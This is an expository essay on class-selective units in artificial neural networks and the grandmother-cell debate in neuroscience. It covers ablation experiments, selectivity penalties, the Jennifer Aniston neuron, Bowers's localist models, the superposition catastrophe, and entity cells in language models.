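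The damage also depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. In the networks of Morcos and colleagues, fixing a unit at its average did more damage than setting it to zero. The average changes the unit's activation on every image, including the many on which a narrowly tuned unit would have been silent. In a few of the networks that Amjad and colleagues tested, however, the average did slightly less damage than zero. With either value, later layers receive a combination of activations that may not have occurred in training, and some of the damage may come from that combination rather than from the loss of the information the unit carried.

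A network can also depend on units that are not selective. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off units and two classes, in which the class depends on whether exactly one of the units is active. Each unit is active for half of the images in each class, so its selectivity index and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Yet if a researcher ablates either unit by holding it at zero, the network can only guess the class.

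Leavitt and Morcos raise a different problem, that ablation removes a unit only after the network has been trained with it. Ablation can therefore show that the trained network depends on a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units.

They therefore changed the training. To the usual loss they added a term for the average class selectivity index, $\mu_{SI}$, calculated within each layer and then across layers:

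$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. For ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, the best penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. For the smaller ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity 2.5-fold without losing accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried. The penalty might simply move selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so they also searched for the most selective combinations. These became less selective as well, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they stayed about the same. High accuracy therefore does not require class-selective units in these networks, although the result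 covers only image classifiers.

This leaves open why networks learn selective units at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network through 90 epochs (complete passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle parts but stayed high in the last part. Removing the most selective units from the early and middle parts did more damage at the start of training than later, but always less than removing random units. In the last part, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output.

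Ranadive and colleagues then applied a selectivity penalty to the early and middle parts of the network at different times in training. A strong penalty from the start lowered accuracy, but the same penalty from the end of the first epoch or later made little difference. They conclude that most selective units in the finished network are left over from a brief early phase in which the network used them as a crude shortcut. The timing result is clear, but the shortcut is an interpretation, based on the finding that early and late layers represent images very similarly at first. The experiment may partly measure how fragile the early phase is, since a weak penalty from the start did no harm and other interventions early in training also do lasting damage.

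If the interpretation is right, it matters for step 4, because a selective unit in the middle of a trained network may be one that the network once depended on and now hardly uses.

### Class labels and the network's own features

All of these measures define selectivity by the classes that people gave the images, but there is no particular reason to expect a network's early layers to be organised by those classes. A filter that responds only to edges at 30 degrees is as narrowly tuned as one of Hubel and Wiesel's neurons, but such edges appear in photographs of tubas, buses and butterflies, so its class selectivity index would be close to zero. Removing it might lower accuracy on many classes, in which case an ablation study would record it as an important but unselective unit.

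This limits what the negative results can establish. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review that discusses the work of Morcos and colleagues, concludes that the units a network needed were just as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning.

That goes further than the evidence. A unit with a low index doesn't separate the classes, but it could still be sharply tuned to an angle, a colour or a texture. Morcos and colleagues are more careful and say that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results may not apply to it.

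Ukita (2018) measured orientation selectivity in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*. Leavitt and Morcos report that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units did better on new images in that study, and that removing highly selective units lowered accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues add that this held for the early layers, and that removing filters from deeper layers had little effect overall. Leavitt and Morcos reply that orientation is much less abstract than class. That is true, but it supports the objection, because it suggests that selectivity matters when researchers measure it for something the layer plausibly computes.

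Even then, selectivity alone may not make a unit useful. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) examines networks that must recognise objects, such as a particular model of car, from angles they never saw in training. A unit that responds only to a Ford Thunderbird, and only from the front, does not help the network recognise a Thunderbird from the side. The paper therefore scores a unit by the geometric mean of its selectivity for the category and its invariance to viewpoint. By this measure, a unit with selectivity of 0.9 and invariance of 0.1 scores 0.3, and is less useful than a unit with 0.6 for both, which scores 0.6.

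Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a better test, using curves as the example. If single units for curves matter, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the unit is for curves. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern across many units, removing that pattern should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. Zhou and colleagues' random rotations come close to this comparison, but a random direction is a weaker alternative to a single unit than a direction chosen because it represents curves.

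### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a well-known selective unit in a language model. The researchers trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They gave it no sentiment labels, but one unit tracked sentiment so well that a classifier using that unit alone was nearly as accurate as one using all of them. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

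In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment unit and removed it. Leavitt and Morcos report that this had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment, although in their other paper they call the effects equivocal. A minimal impact is compatible with the findings that the unit can classify reviews and steer the text. Other units can carry the same information, and forcing a unit to an extreme value can change the text even if the network works without it. Steering therefore shows that a unit can influence the output, but not that the network depends on it.

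In other language networks, selective units did matter more than others. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) trained a simple classifier to predict linguistic properties from a network's neurons, and ranked the neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. Amjad and colleagues report that removing the top neurons harmed part-of-speech labelling more than removing the same number from the bottom. Some properties depended on few neurons, while others were widely distributed. The result shows where the information is, but not whether the network needs those neurons to translate or predict text.

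Classifiers of this kind, called linear probes, have the same weakness in image networks. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated the highly selective units that probes identify as most important and found surprisingly little damage. The language-model neurons that GPT-4 described most confidently also had little or no causal effect. Entropy neurons, by contrast, measurably change a model's predictions.

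### Where a unit's effect comes from

A network may depend on a unit for inputs other than the ones that gave the unit its name. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that produce its lower activations are often very different from those that produce its highest.

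The AlexNet monarch unit shows how this can happen. A unit in the next layer receives the monarch unit's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so adding up the monarch unit's activations gives an estimate of what it passes on. Its mean activation is 39 on the 1,241 monarch photographs and about 1.6 on the 720,295 others, which gives totals of about 48,000 and 1,150,000. Monarchs therefore account for about 4 per cent of what the unit passes on. The 60 images that activate the unit most, at no more than 95 each, account for less than half a per cent.

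These shares only approximate shares of causal effect, because a strong signal is more likely than a weak one to change an answer. But a description based on the 60 strongest images does not cover the rest of the unit's output, and ablation removes all of the output. If removing the unit lowered accuracy on some other class, the butterfly description would not explain why.

### Breaking one game

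In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran three video games, and treated each transistor as a neuron and each game as a behaviour. Some transistors looked tuned because their activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn. Removing some transistors broke only one of the games.

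The chip has no transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong, though a lesion study would seem to have found one if removing a transistor broke only that game. The chip's transistors make up general components that add, store or move numbers. The other games didn't need that transistor, but a fourth game might have. Neither the tuning nor the damage revealed how the chip works, and both would have encouraged a false account of it.

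A defender of selective units can reply that a transistor is too small a part for the comparison, and that training may align a network's units with meaningful features, which chip designers don't try to do with transistors. The bed filter gives this reply some support. Youth hostels and bedrooms are places with beds, so the damage from removing the filter matches its tuning, which makes a coincidence less likely. A transistor's response to brightness, by contrast, doesn't help predict which game will fail without it. Still, knowing that the filter responds to beds and that the network needs it for youth hostels doesn't explain how the network tells a youth hostel from a bedroom.

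A unit can also be perfectly describable and have no effect on the model's output. Unit A, which fires only on mentions of Tuesday, might have output weights close to zero, so that later layers receive almost nothing from it. Its description would be correct for every input, but deleting it would leave the model's text unchanged. Deleting it would also change nothing if the model had ten such units and any nine were enough. To tell these cases apart, a tester could remove all the units that respond to Tuesday at once and then ask the model which day follows Monday.

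## Grandmother cells in neuroscience

Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a joke about an imaginary neurosurgeon who had found several thousand "mother cells" in the brain. These cells responded only to a mother, whether she appeared alive or stuffed, upside down or in a caricature. The surgeon removed all of them from Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's 1969 novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, and cured him of his obsession with his mother. He then moved on to grandmother cells. Researchers later tried a similar experiment on networks, removing every unit that responds to one thing to see what the network can no longer do. In the joke, the cells' narrow tuning correctly indicates their function, since removing the cells that respond only to a mother ends Portnoy's obsession with his.

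The idea also had serious supporters. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" units, single neurons that each respond to something as complex as a face or a hand. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" in which a perception consists of activity in a small number of neurons, each with a meaning about as specific as a word's. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) cites Barlow's much later claim that grandmother cells exist and that researchers could by then record from them reliably. Most neuroscientists disagreed, and the term became a way to ridicule opponents. Charles Connor remarked in 2005 that nobody wanted to be accused of believing in grandmother cells.

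### One neuron, seven photographs

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported recordings from the medial temporal lobes of patients with epilepsy. One patient saw seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, mixed with 80 of animals, buildings and other famous people. One of the patient's neurons fired for all seven and barely fired for the rest. In another patient, a neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman and her written name. Waydo and colleagues based their estimate on the team's recordings of 1,425 units.

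The team showed several pictures of each person to rule out simpler explanations. In Scientific American's *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron*, Quian Quiroga gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona. A neuron that fires for one photograph of him might be responding to his shirt's colours, his posture or the ball. Those explanations fail if it fires equally for many photographs with different clothes, poses and backgrounds.

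This test establishes invariance, meaning that the neuron responds to one person however she appears, but not that it responds only to her. The next day, the team showed the same patient many more pictures connected with Aniston, and the neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. It had not responded to pictures of Aniston with her former husband, Brad Pitt, according to Nature News (2005). The name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is therefore inaccurate, because it leaves out Kudrow and includes pictures that the neuron did not respond to.

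The experimenters were cautious about calling the neurons grandmother cells. Their Scientific American article, *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, says they often find neurons that respond to more than one concept. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, notes that Quian Quiroga does not regard the neurons as grandmother cells, at least in the original sense.

### Bowers's argument

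In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the University of Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that researchers were giving up on grandmother cells too easily. He was criticising psychology's distributed models of reading and recognition. In a localist model, each familiar word or face has its own unit. In a distributed model, each is represented by a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Zimmer (2009) compares a distributed model to a stadium crowd that makes giant pictures by holding up coloured squares. One person may hold up the same colour for several pictures, so nobody can tell from a single square which picture the crowd is showing.

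The best-known distributed models belong to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) approach, whose supporters often claim that their models resemble the brain more closely than localist ones do. Bowers argued that the evidence favours the other side:

1. Recordings show that some neurons respond very selectively to familiar things.
2. Localist models predict such neurons.
3. The distributed models that psychologists use do not predict them, because each unit in those models responds to many unrelated things.
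4. So the recordings favour localist coding.

The second premise needs some explanation, because few recorded neurons respond to only one thing. Bowers replied that localist units also respond to more than one thing. His example was the interactive activation model, published by James McClelland and David Rumelhart in 1981, which identifies four-letter words. It has a layer of units for letters, one for each letter in each position, and above it a layer with one unit for each word. When the model is shown "blur", the units for all four letters excite the "blur" unit, but three of them also excite the "blue" unit, which becomes partly active. The model still identifies the word correctly because the "blur" unit is the most active.

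A scientist who recorded from the "blue" unit would therefore see it respond to at least two words. Bowers concluded that the important question is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not what it responds to. The "blue" unit responds to "blur" but stands only for "blue". On this view, localists should expect weak responses to similar things, and researchers who reject grandmother cells whenever a neuron responds to a second face have misunderstood the theory.

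### Selective neurons in a distributed code

McClelland was also a founder of the PDP approach. In their 2010 reply to Bowers, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland reject the third premise. They distinguish two properties of a code. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that any one thing activates, and perplexity is how unrelated the things that activate one neuron are. A distributed code can have any combination of the two. In the rat hippocampus, for instance, a neuron typically fires when the animal is in a particular place, so its response is sparse. But the same neuron can fire in completely different places in two very similar environments, so knowing where it fires in one room doesn't help predict where it will fire in the next.

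According to Plaut and McClelland, learning determines how sparse a model's units are in the PDP approach. Units tend to respond broadly when similar inputs need similar outputs, as with regular spellings and their pronunciations, because this helps the model generalise. But broad responses cause interference when similar inputs need very different outputs. For example, "blur" and "blue" look alike but have unrelated meanings, and two people's faces may differ only slightly. Plaut and McClelland expect sparser activity for tasks like these, so they would not be surprised by a few highly selective neurons in areas that recognise faces.

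Bowers had anticipated this reply. He wrote that many researchers regard dense codes as a central claim of the PDP approach, so if the models learned sparse or local codes, that would falsify the claim. Plaut and McClelland answer that most of the researchers he cites support localist models. They seem right that selective neurons don't refute distributed coding in general. But if the PDP approach is compatible with nearly any degree of selectivity, its supporters can't cite the recordings as evidence for it either. Plaut and McClelland's prediction about tasks is more useful, because researchers can test it by comparing neurons that serve different tasks.

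They also question the distinction between responding and coding. Bowers never defined "codes for", so they propose that a unit codes for a word if the model's knowledge of the word lies in that unit's connections. By this standard, the interactive activation model is clearly localist, because without its unit for "time", the model no longer knows that "time" is a word. But nobody can find out where knowledge lies from recordings alone, and all of Bowers's evidence came from recordings. His distinction makes localist theory compatible with neurons that respond to several things, but it also means that a neuron responding to only one thing is weak evidence for the theory.

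### The pictures nobody showed

The first premise depends on how many things the researchers tested. Plaut and McClelland discuss a study by Young and Yamane, who recorded from 850 neurons in the temporal lobes of monkeys looking at 27 faces. One neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. If the other 849 stand for faces outside the set, as a localist would presumably say, then the selective neuron might have responded to other faces too. Or it might have responded to some part of the face that was unusual among the 27 but common in other faces.

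Bowers thought that the 50 to 150 objects in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be versions of the same person. Plaut and McClelland point out that this can't be right, because the estimate concerns distinct things. If a person knows $U$ things and a neuron responds to one of them, it responds to a fraction $1/U$. Waydo and colleagues put the fraction between 0.2 and 1 per cent, so $U$ would be between 100 and 500, but an adult recognises at least 10,000 objects. Even the more selective group in Magyar and Collins's model, at 0.1 per cent, would imply a person who knows only 1,000 things.

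These are averages, so a few neurons could still respond to only one thing. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, found that the 2005 recordings could fit the grandmother-cell hypothesis, provided that other cells represent the same input with a distributed code.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, go further and suggest that "localist" and "distributed" are points on one continuum. They argue that researchers would be better off measuring how sparse a code is, and they expect distributed codes in the areas that first receive sensory signals and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. This avoids a dispute over labels, but a localist can reply that it leaves Bowers's question unanswered. If the response threshold is low enough, a neuron that responds strongly to Aniston and weakly to 49 people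 who look like her could have the same sparseness as one that responds to Aniston and 49 unrelated things, but only the first would be a localist unit in Bowers's sense.

### Toast and tulips

Plaut and McClelland's main objection is that a localist theory has to specify which things get their own unit. A grandmother is an easy case, because she is one person whom her grandchild has met many times. But people see many things only once and still recognise them. Plaut and McClelland's example is a particular piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten one morning. He would never have seen that piece before, so he would have had to recognise it from his experience of other pieces.

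Toast varies in its bread, how well done it is and what is on it, and a person can notice any of these differences when it matters. If the theory gives all toast one unit, that unit can't represent the difference between burnt toast and good toast. If burnt toast has its own unit, the same problem arises for the kinds of burnt toast. The theory could instead have one unit for every piece of toast a person has seen and recognise a new piece by the combined activity of these units. Plaut and McClelland reply that the knowledge would then lie in many units together, which is a distributed representation.

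In a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers repeats his 2010 answer that a grandmother cell stands for a class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. On this view, McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it apart from the others. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and he sees a tulip when that unit's activity passes a threshold. Each tulip still looks different to him because it also activates a different set of neurons at lower levels of the visual system.

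The tulip objection is mainly about how a person recognises something new, although Bowers presents it as a claim that the brain has too few neurons. His answer brings the two sides closer together, because the tulip unit identifies the flower as a tulip while a pattern over many other neurons represents what is particular about it. A person choosing the freshest tulip must get that information from the pattern. How much the brain relies on the single unit for recognition may then vary with the task.

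The neuroscientist Doris Tsao did object to the numbers, asking in an interview how a brain could have a cell for each of the world's six billion people. Bowers replied that nobody had proposed this, since the theory covers only familiar people and things. Plaut and McClelland put the number of neurons in the medial temporal lobe at about a billion, which would be enough to give each of 30,000 familiar things over 30,000 neurons.

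### Removing the tree neurons

A neuron could be a perfect grandmother cell and still play no part in recognition. In *Grandmother cells*, Thomas and French (2016) imagine a machine that measures a person's weight, heart rate and cholesterol and then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. The colour of a light on the machine perfectly indicates which dish is coming, but disconnecting the light would not change the meal. Thomas and French accept that grandmother cells may exist but doubt that the brain uses them much.

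Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which monkeys learned to distinguish about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things. Rufin Vogels recorded from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Some neurons responded only to trees or only to other things, but none of these responded to every picture in its category. Thomas, Vogels and a colleague then used a Kohonen network, a program that learns to sort data by similarity, to tell from the recordings whether the monkey had seen a tree. It was right 83 per cent of the time.

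When Thomas and French removed the 57 category-selective neurons from the data, the program did about as well as before. When they instead removed 49 neurons that responded to both categories but preferred one, it did much worse. They suggest that the selective neurons responded to too few pictures to cover a whole category. The broader neurons were unreliable individually but informative as a group. For example, if five independent neurons each indicate the right category 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time.

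However, the team removed these neurons only from the program's data, not from the monkeys' brains. The result shows that a program can classify the pictures without the selective neurons, but the monkey's brain may combine the signals differently. In his blog post, Bowers agrees with a related criticism of another study, that a classifier can succeed with neurons that are not important for the function. A classifier can also succeed without neurons that the brain uses. In addition, the tree neurons may not be grandmother cells in Bowers's sense, because a neuron that stands for trees in general should pass its threshold for nearly every tree, and these neurons missed some.

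Thomas and French also cite patients with brain damage, who come closer to Lettvin's Portnoy. If single neurons or small groups of them were responsible for recognising one person, some patients should have lost the ability to recognise that person and nobody else. Thomas and French know of no such case. In a review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of certain categories, the losses covered broad classes, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. People with prosopagnosia lose the ability to recognise faces in general.

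A defender of grandmother cells could reply that the brain has many scattered copies of each cell, so an injury rarely destroys them all. Thomas and French consider this unlikely, because neurons with similar preferences usually lie close together. But if grandmother cells lie close to cells for similar faces, an injury that destroys one group will also destroy the other, and the patient will lose many faces at once, as the patients in these cases did. The absence of very narrow losses is therefore evidence against a single small cluster of cells for one person, but much weaker evidence against grandmother cells that lie among similar cells.

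Thomas and French describe three ways grandmother cells might relate to the neurons that control behaviour. The cells might have no outgoing connections, like the light on the machine. They might be the only route to those neurons, so that losing them would be disastrous for recognising the person they respond to. Or they might work alongside a distributed group of neurons that is sufficient without them. Thomas and French think the third is the most likely. In that case, removing a cell would probably not reveal its contribution, as with the redundant units in image classifiers.

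### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Chang and Tsao (2017) believed they had ruled out grandmother cells for faces. They showed monkeys pictures of human faces and found that each neuron's firing rate followed one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", in which every face is a point. About 200 such neurons were enough to specify any face. No neuron they recorded responded selectively to one person.

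Bowers objects that the monkeys didn't know any of these people, and no version of the theory predicts that a monkey will have a neuron for an unfamiliar human. Bowers, Martin and Gale extend the criticism in *Researchers keep rejecting grandmother cells* (2019). They argue that the main evidence against grandmother cells is irrelevant because it comes from studies that looked for selective responses to unfamiliar things. They want researchers to compare neurons with the units of existing models that include grandmother cells, using things the animal or person can identify.

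This seems a fair criticism of the monkey study, which established how the brain represents faces it has never seen, but it doesn't apply to the recordings from patients. Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose famous people and places because the patients would recognise them, and those recordings led to the estimate that a typical neuron responds to dozens of things. The recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, though, while Bowers's theory is about how the visual system recognises words, objects and faces. Plaut and McClelland make the same point against Bowers, who had used the hippocampal neurons as evidence for his theory. If those neurons are too far from the visual system to count against the theory, they can't support it either.

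### What would count as a grandmother cell

Much of this disagreement arises because people test different hypotheses under the same name. The psychologist Max Coltheart, commenting on Bowers's post, objected even to the word "category", because for him a grandmother cell responds to one specific individual and not to a class of things, however narrow. Bowers allows both kinds, so he would count a neuron for hands as well as a neuron for Jennifer Aniston. The table orders four versions of the hypothesis from strictest to loosest.

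| Version | What the neuron must do | Does the Aniston neuron qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Respond to one individual only, and be the only neuron that does | No, because it also fired for Lisa Kudrow |
| Coltheart's | Respond to one individual only | No, for the same reason |
| Bowers's | Respond most strongly to one familiar person or kind of thing, and less to similar ones | Possibly, depending on how strongly it fired for Kudrow and what else activates it |
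| Loosest | Respond more strongly to some familiar thing than to any other | Almost certainly, since nearly every neuron does |

A single response to a second person refutes the strictest version of the grandmother cell hypothesis, while the loosest version is nearly impossible to refute. Some localists add that every familiar thing must have at least one neuron that responds to it most strongly, but this hardly makes the loosest version easier to refute. If each of a billion neurons responded most strongly to one of 30,000 things, chosen at random, each thing would have about 33,000 such neurons, even if they all responded to hundreds of other things too.

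Bowers's version is the one worth testing, but it depends on what "similar" means. In the interactive activation model, the "blue" unit responds to "blur" because the two words share letters. If the Aniston neuron works the same way, it should respond weakly to strangers who look like her. Kudrow's picture could be such a case, since both actresses have fair hair. But they also appeared in the same television series, and the model doesn't predict that a neuron will respond to people because the patient associates them with each other. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing the patient strangers who look like Aniston and colleagues of hers who don't.

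## Grandmother cells in deep networks

Researchers cannot show a patient everything she would recognise, so they cannot tell from brain recordings what else a neuron responds to. In a small enough artificial network, they can test every possible input, then delete a unit and see what the network can no longer do. Bowers took up this kind of work after his 2009 argument for grandmother cells, and his group's networks contain some of the clearest localist units reported.

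### Networks that remember lists

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory at once. Some of its hidden units came to respond to a single letter or word, and the more words the network had to hold, the more such units it developed. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) shows one of the 200 hidden units responding selectively to the word "cot". When the 2014 team trained the network on one word at a time, each unit responded to many words.

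The most complete study is the follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015). The team built artificial words from one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. (Some vowels, such as "ea", are pairs of letters, but the team treats each as one letter.) The network had 30 input units, one per letter, then 200 hidden units and 30 output units. On each trial it received a list of up to nine words and had to reproduce them in order. The team varied the vocabulary size and whether the network learned words in lists or one at a time.

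After training, they recorded every hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words, shown one at a time. They scored a unit for a given letter as its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit scores above 0 only if every word with the letter activates it more than every word without it. Unit 18 scored 0.73 for "k". None of the AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues measured came close to separating a class this completely.

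| Training | Performance on new words | Units scoring above 0.1 for a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81% correct | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100% correct | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | Very poor | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | Nearly as good as on familiar words | 33 |

The 33 units covered 23 of the 30 letters. Fourteen of them scored at least 0.5, each for a different letter, and the best scored 0.99 for "i". When the team repeated the simulations five times, only the networks trained on lists from the large vocabulary developed such units.

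Each letter unit, such as the one for "k", responds to 100 of the 1,000 words, so it is selective for a letter but fairly broadly tuned to words. No word has its own unit, and each is represented by a pattern across the letter units. The network is therefore localist for letters and distributed for words. The "cot" unit from the earlier study is a stronger example of a grandmother cell.

### The superposition catastrophe

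Bowers and colleagues explain the letter units by a problem that the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described in 1986. Suppose that a network represents four people by patterns over four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monica | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This works well for one person at a time. But if the network has to remember Rachel and Monica together, the activations add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, and Joey and Ross together give the same total, so the two pairs can't be told apart from the units' activity. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. It disappears if each person has their own unit. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014), a press release about the earlier study, illustrates this solution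 with three of these names.

The number of people the network has learned matters too. If it has learned only Rachel, Monica and Joey, each possible pair gives a different pattern: 1, 1, 1, 1 for Rachel and Monica, 2, 1, 1, 0 for Rachel and Joey, and 1, 0, 2, 1 for Monica and Joey. The network can therefore identify which familiar people are present. But if Ross, whom it has not learned, appears with Joey, it will identify the pair as Rachel and Monica. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, who built the memory model that Bowers and colleagues adapted, had suggested that their network handled ambiguity by selecting the most likely familiar sequence.

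That would explain why the network trained on lists from 30 words could recall familiar lists but not new words. With 300 words, too many combinations produce the same blend, and guessing from familiarity no longer works. The network trained on 300 words developed letter units, and since new words consist of familiar letters, it could recall them too. Networks trained on single words generalised without any localist units, so generalising did not by itself require them.

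Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder to check whether longer training, rather than the overlap, had produced the units. They reduced the hidden layer in steps from 200 units to 10. The smallest network needed ten million trials, but no unit in any of the reduced networks scored above 0.5. They also retrained three earlier memory models. The one that had failed on new items contained no units above 0.5, while the two that had succeeded contained 18 and 12. This fits the explanation, although a large vocabulary might produce both letter units and generalisation without one causing the other.

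The superposition catastrophe happens when a task makes overlapping patterns occur together. It is easy to confuse with superposition in the sense of Elhage and colleagues, which does little harm as long as the features that share units rarely occur together. Memorising lists makes features occur together more often. A given opening consonant appears in one word in ten, but in about 61 per cent of nine-word lists (1 − 0.9⁹). In the toy model of superposition, each feature present in at least half of the inputs had its own unit, so one would roughly expect letter units in a network trained on lists. The parallel is only rough, because the network trained on lists of 30 words developed no letter units, although each letter appeared about as often in its training.

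Networks don't always need localist units to remember lists, either. Bowers and colleagues cite memory models that use distributed codes and avoid the problem by never having two items active at once, for example by storing their order in the connections between units.

The networks are also tiny, and their input layer already had one unit for each letter, so a hidden unit for "k" needed little more than a strong connection from the "k" input. A network that learns from photographs has no butterfly input to copy. The recordings covered every possible word, but only one word at a time, while the network had learned to hold up to nine words in order. There are about 10¹⁸ possible lists of six words, and a unit that signals "k" when one word is present might signal something more complicated in the middle of a list.

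The contrast between lists and single items doesn't hold in all networks either. Bowers reports in his 2017 summary that a network with 500 hidden units was trained on one photograph at a time to map several images of a person to the same output. Sixteen of its units each came to fire selectively for one face. His group did not yet know whether this was due to the many images per person or to the photographs themselves.

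### Removing the letter units

Bowers and colleagues removed the letter units one at a time and tested the network on all 1,000 words. Four of the 33 units were less active for words that contained their letter. Removing one of the other 29 almost never affected words without its letter, but the network failed on an average of 25 per cent of words with it. So when removing one of these units caused errors, its tuning correctly predicted which words would be affected.

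Tuning was a much worse guide to the amount of damage. Grouping the units in the study's table by selectivity gives these averages:

| Selectivity score | Number of units | Average failure on words with the unit's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 6 | 3% |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 8 | 27% |
| 0.11 to 0.49 | 15 | 33% |

The six most selective units, the obvious candidates for grandmother cells, hardly mattered to the network's recall. The most selective, unit 155, had a selectivity score of 0.99 for the letter "i", yet the network recalled every "i" word without it. Bowers and colleagues suggest that unit 152, which also responded to "i" and scored 0.42, may have compensated for its loss. But when they removed unit 152 and kept unit 155, the network failed on every "i" word. The two units were therefore not interchangeable, and the network apparently relied on the less selective one. Only one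 unit was selective for "x", with a score of 0.86, and removing it also had no effect. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the network probably also had a distributed code for "x".

Two of the inverted units did more damage when removed than any of the highly selective ones. Removing unit 92, which was less active for words with "v", made the network fail on 97 per cent of the words without "v". Removing a similar unit for "o" made it fail on every word without "o". These units are active for nine words in ten, but their functions are easy to state (for unit 92, "anything but v"), so they also count against the assumption that broad units have no simple description.

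Bowers and colleagues point out that a brain would presumably have many copies of each localist unit. If so, the lesion results neither count against the theory nor lend it much support.

### Detectors, number units and Spider-Man

Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, argued that much larger networks also often learn localist codes. He based this on the dozens of studies of single units in deep networks that computer scientists had published by then. He thought this undermined PDP theory, although Plaut and McClelland had already argued that the theory allows for selective units.

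His evidence included images generated by activation maximisation, and he considered a recognisable image consistent with localist coding. His later AlexNet study with Gale found few such images for hidden units. Three other well-known claims about selective units also do not establish that a unit is strictly localist, each for a different reason.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues claimed that units in a scene-recognition network had become object detectors. Their evidence was the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly. As with the monarch butterfly unit, the top images don't show what else activates each unit.

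Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how a recurrent language model makes a verb agree with a subject many words earlier. They found that two units, one for singular subjects and one for plural, carried most of this information over long distances, and that removing either unit harmed agreement in the sentences that relied on it. The evidence that these units matter is strong, but they differ from grandmother cells because a singular subject is a property of a vast number of sentences, not one familiar thing. Other units also carried the information over short distances.

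In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) described a neuron in CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with captions, that responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings and to the written word "spider". They compared it to the Halle Berry neuron, which likewise responded to one concept in very different forms. The CLIP neuron also responded to ordinary spiders, much as the Jennifer Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow.

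### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that a language model uses to retrieve facts about a particular person, place or work. They call these neurons entity cells, after grandmother cells. They chose 200 popular entities, such as Barack Obama and Toy Story, and searched seven models for the best candidate neuron for each.

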